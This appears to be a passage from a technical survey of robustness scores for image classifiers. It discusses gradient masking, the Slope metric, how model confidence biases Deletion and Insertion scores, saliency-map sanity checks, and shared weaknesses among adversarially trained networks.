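In a real network nobody knows $a$, so Weng and colleagues estimated it from sampled points. They tested a seven-layer CIFAR network with the smooth activation tanh. For the runner-up class, the estimate averaged 0.024 without curvature and 0.026 with it, while a strong L2 attack needed 0.101. For a random target class, the estimate averaged 0.049 without curvature and 0.036 with it, while the attack needed 0.264. The estimates are about a quarter of the attack's figure or less. Either they are too low or a better attack exists, and the experiment doesn't show which. Estimating curvature at many points also takes far more computation than computing a single gradient.

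### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes even CLEVER, which searches for the steepest gradient around the image, overestimate the perturbation needed to fool a model, as on the network with rounded pixel values. CLEVER applies only to functions without jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps take up a share $\delta$ of each step, a randomly sampled pixel value lands on one with probability $\delta$, and any fixed number of samples will miss the ramps if they are narrow enough. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\delta$ has to be well below 1/3,072, because a sampled point has a nonzero gradient if even one of its 3,072 values lies on a ramp.

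He also described a cause that requires no unusual layer. Sigmoid units, which map their input to a value between 0 and 1, can saturate so far that the computer rounds their slope to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so someone who gets a good score can't tell whether the model is robust or the method has failed.

Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it, and that its many sampled points will probably extend beyond a small masked region. For rounding and similar steps, they compute the gradient as if the step had done nothing. They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. For the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without such a step, 0.102 after reducing the colours from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 after JPEG compression, so the masking no longer raised the score. But this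 remedy works only if the user knows which step to replace, so it doesn't address Goodfellow's point about failures without warning.

Goodfellow's argument applies even more strongly to explanation maps. A plain gradient map uses the gradient at only one point, so masking that misleads CLEVER across thousands of samples will almost always distort the map too. Milder masking, confined to a small region around the image, can distort the map even when CLEVER's samples fall outside that region. If the map uses the gradient of the loss instead of a logit, a saturated softmax can also bring its values close to zero. LIME avoids this error because it doesn't use gradients, but it barely tests the neighbourhood of the image where an attacker searches.

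### The Slope metric

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Slope*, proposed a simple test for masked gradients. It compares the rise in loss that the gradient predicts for one attack step with the rise that actually occurs. For a step of size $\eta$,

$$S(x) = \frac{\eta\,\|g\|_q}{L(x+\delta,y)-L(x,y)},$$

where $g$ is the loss gradient, $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of the norm that limits the step, and $\delta$ is the step that the gradient recommends. The numerator is the first-order bound. A value near 1 means that the prediction was about right. Between 0 and 1, the loss rose more than predicted. At 0 or below, the gradient was useless or pointed the wrong way.

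Pintor and colleagues applied the metric to four networks. Two had defences known to mask gradients: k-winners-take-all, which passes on only the most active units of each layer, and defensive distillation, which makes the loss gradient zero almost everywhere. The table gives the metric's values at one example point per case.

| Network | Slope |
|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | −0.002 |
| Distillation, cross-entropy loss | 0.000 |
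| Distillation, loss on the logits | 1.003 |
| Ordinary training | 0.260 |
| Adversarial training | 1.188 |

The second and third rows describe the same network. A size score computed from its cross-entropy gradient would rate it as almost perfectly robust, while the loss on the logits gives an accurate gradient. In the first row, the gradient predicted that the loss would rise, but it fell by several hundred times the predicted amount.

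A value between 0 and 1 means that the step did more damage than the gradient predicted, so a size score may understate the danger. The loss of the ordinary network rose almost four times as much as its gradient predicted. The discrepancy is much larger for Model B. The same ratio, applied to its margin, is about 0.05 for a step of 0.01 and 0.005 for a step of 0.1, yet both values would pass as unmasked because they are positive.

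The step size therefore matters. Pintor and colleagues used L-infinity steps of at most 0.01, about a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so a network whose loss becomes steep only beyond that distance would pass the test. The ratio also becomes unstable when the loss hardly changes, so the spread of values over many images is more informative than their mean. Four networks is a small sample, but the test needs only one gradient and two loss evaluations per image.

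### Confidence and explanation quality

Some users may not compute a robustness score and instead assume that the model with better explanations is more robust. This is risky if they judge the explanations by Deletion and Insertion, two common measures of explanation quality. Deletion blanks out pixels in order of importance and records the probability of the class after each step. A small area under the resulting curve is good, because the probability falls quickly when the map ranks the pixels that matter first. Insertion adds the pixels to an empty image in the same order, and a large area is good.

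Deletion and Insertion scores both depend on the model's confidence in the original image. Suppose two networks have equally good maps, and each network's probability falls linearly to zero as pixels are removed. If one starts at 0.9 and the other at 0.5, the areas under their curves are 0.45 and 0.25. The less confident network scores better under Deletion and worse under Insertion.

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, found this effect in twelve ImageNet networks with nine explanation methods. A network's average confidence correlated with its average Deletion score (rank correlation 0.88). For every group of methods, the adversarially trained networks did better on Deletion and the ordinary ones on Insertion, probably because adversarial training lowers confidence. The table gives the average confidence of five architectures on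 images that both the ordinary and adversarially trained versions classified correctly, and the accuracy of the adversarially trained version under a seven-step PGD attack with an L2 budget of 3.

| Architecture | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, robust | Accuracy under attack, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.79 | 0.41 | 22.27 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 29.65 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.78 | 0.49 | 31.23 |
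| ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 36.11 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 41.76 |

The ordinary versions all had an accuracy below 1% under attack. Treating low confidence as a sign of robustness would therefore rank all 25 pairs of an ordinary and a robust network correctly. Among the five robust networks, the same rule ranks nine of the ten pairs backwards and ties on the other. Deletion scores follow confidence closely, so they should tend to misrank the robust networks too. This fits the published averages, in which AlexNet, whose robust version is the weakest of the five, had the best Deletion score of any architecture and ResNet-50 had one of the worst.

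Two more ResNet-50s, trained on a mix of clean and attacked images, kept a confidence of about 0.9 and scored much like the ordinary network under Deletion. Nourelahi and colleagues report accuracies of 69.02% and 73.55% for them under attack. The higher figure is twice what full adversarial training achieved on the same architecture, so a stronger attack would probably lower it considerably. If the reported accuracies were right, Deletion's failure to separate these two models from the ordinary network would be the clearest ranking error.

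None of the twelve networks was best on all three of clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and explanation quality, so a user who wants the best of each has to choose between them. A good result on one also does not replace measuring the others.

The table is also relevant to the brittle-score. Confidence could explain why that score is lower for robust models than for ordinary ones. But the brittle-score also ranked nearly all of the robust models that Vora and Samala scored in the right order, and confidence alone would have reversed that order if the more robust of them are also more confident. Nobody reports the confidence of these models, so this is only a hint that something else contributes to the score.

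People may also be unable to read a map that scores well under Deletion and Insertion. In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) hid random parts of each picture and gave high importance to regions whose absence changed the class probability most. People could make little sense of most of the resulting maps. For a ResNet-101, however, the maps beat Grad-CAM under both Insertion (0.844 against 0.687) and Deletion (0.088 against 0.174). Chowdhury and colleagues take this as evidence against the two measures, but the maps may have been accurate and the network may have relied on pixels that people would not choose. Neither measure tests what happens under a small perturbation.

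### Disagreement between explanation methods

Whether a robust network scores higher than an ordinary one can depend on the explanation method. Nourelahi and colleagues also checked whether each map pointed to the object that people had marked in the photograph. With the three gradient-based methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP), robust networks did significantly better than ordinary ones. With Grad-CAM, CAM and the methods that blank out parts of the image, there was no significant difference.

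In *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability* (2024), Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues divided the average importance of the object's pixels by that of the background, using 1,200 pictures in which they had outlined the object by hand. This ratio was higher for networks trained with PGD under five of six explanation methods. The exception was guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass. Santos and colleagues measured robustness only with the single-step fast gradient sign method, so we can't tell from their data whether the ratio ranks the robust networks correctly. Both studies compare ordinary and robust networks as groups and do not rank individual models.

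A likely reason for the disagreement is that the methods use different layers of the network. Santos and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients at successive layers and compared the maps of networks that had the same architecture but different training. At the input, the maps of two adversarially trained networks agreed much better than those of two ordinary ones, but this difference nearly disappeared towards the last layers. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, so it may miss the difference that a robustness score should measure. Someone who compares an ordinary and a robust network by how well their Grad-CAM maps mark the object could easily rate the two as equal.

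### Maps that hardly depend on the weights

A map can't help rank models if it looks the same for a network that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

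Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM stayed almost the same when the weights became random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. A score based on such a map would give a trained network and a random one nearly the same value, and any remaining differences between models would be weak evidence about robustness. This may be why guided backpropagation was also the exception in the comparison by Santos and colleagues.

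For Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random. The rank correlation of the absolute values also stayed high, while the correlation of the signed values dropped to zero almost at once. Multiplying by the image causes this. For four pixels with values $(0, 0, 0.1, 0.9)$, the gradients $(5,-2,1,2)$ and $(1,4,-2,-1)$ have little in common, but their products with the pixel values are $(0,0,0.1,1.8)$ and $(0,0,-0.2,-0.9)$. These two maps rank the pixels identically by absolute value and in exactly opposite order by signed value.

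This is a problem for spread scores because the evenness metrics and the Gini index use absolute values, which discard the signs, where the effect of the random weights was clearest. Scores computed from Integrated Gradients must partly depend on the picture. Comparing models on the same pictures removes differences between datasets, but the pictures' shared contribution still makes differences between models harder to detect.

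Later work questioned the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the data. If a photograph has one main object, a map that marks that object looks right for almost any network. The paper used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and their maps differed from those of a random network. So guided backpropagation does respond to the weights when the picture has more than one object to mark. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes the layer-by-layer version of the test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that numerical similarity measures sometimes distinguished maps that looked the same to people,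 so the result also depends on the comparison method.

Most robustness scores use datasets with one main object per picture, where the original warning still applies. Passing the test is not enough either, because it shows only that a map depends on the weights, and that dependence may not be the kind that matters for robustness. Grad-CAM passed, yet its maps located objects about equally well in robust and ordinary networks.

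### Similar maps in different robust networks

Adversarially trained networks tend to have similar maps even when their architectures differ. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simplified the loss gradient to three values: positive, negative, or too small to count. They compared four ordinary and four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, including a ResNet-50 and two kinds of transformer. The ordinary networks' maps were noisy and had almost nothing in common, while the robust networks' maps concentrated on the object and consistently resembled one another. Santos and colleagues found the same pattern on smaller datasets with every method they tried except Grad-CAM.

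Santos and colleagues derive this similarity from the alignment result of Etmann and colleagues, arguing that two linear classifiers with the same robustness should have nearly the same gradient. That follows only if the two classifiers have the same radius on every image. For the two-pixel image $(3,4)$, the weights $(4,3)$ and $(44,117)$ both give a radius of 4.8, but their directions differ by more than 30 degrees. Shared training is a simpler explanation, because it removes sensitivity to pixels that matter little for the class and keeps sensitivity to the object.

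Even a tidy map marks the places where the network is still sensitive. If several networks are sensitive in the same places and directions, a perturbation that fools one is more likely to fool the others. Suppose a set of perturbations fools each of two networks on 40% of the images. Both networks fail together on 16% of the images if the failures are independent, but on 40% if they coincide completely. A score computed for one model at a time doesn't distinguish these cases, so it can overrate a second network added as a safeguard.

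So far, the shared weakness among classifiers looks modest. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, ordinary PGD perturbations made for one robust classifier fooled another on only 1.4% to 13.6% of images. Some similarity is also unavoidable, since any accurate classifier has to respond to changes in the object.

### Checks for each error

Each of these errors calls for a different check, and most are cheap compared with a full attack.

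- **Curvature and masking.** Compute Slope at several step sizes up to the full budget, and treat small positive values as a warning for size scores. Then attack a sample of images with a method that uses no gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* recommends treating gradient masking as a matter of degree, so it is worth reporting the values even when none of them is negative.
- **Confidence.** Divide each model's logits by a constant chosen so that all models have the same average confidence, then compute the score again. If the order of the models changes, the first ranking depended at least partly on confidence.
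- **Dependence on the weights.** Give each network random weights and compute its score on the same images. If the random networks score within the range of the trained ones, the map is unsuitable for ranking them.
- **Choice of method.** Repeat the ranking with a map from a different depth, for example an input gradient beside Grad-CAM. If the two rankings differ, attack the models that changed places.
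- **Shared weak points.** Compare the models' maps in pairs on the same images, keeping the signs. Where two maps are similar, test the perturbations made for each model on the other.
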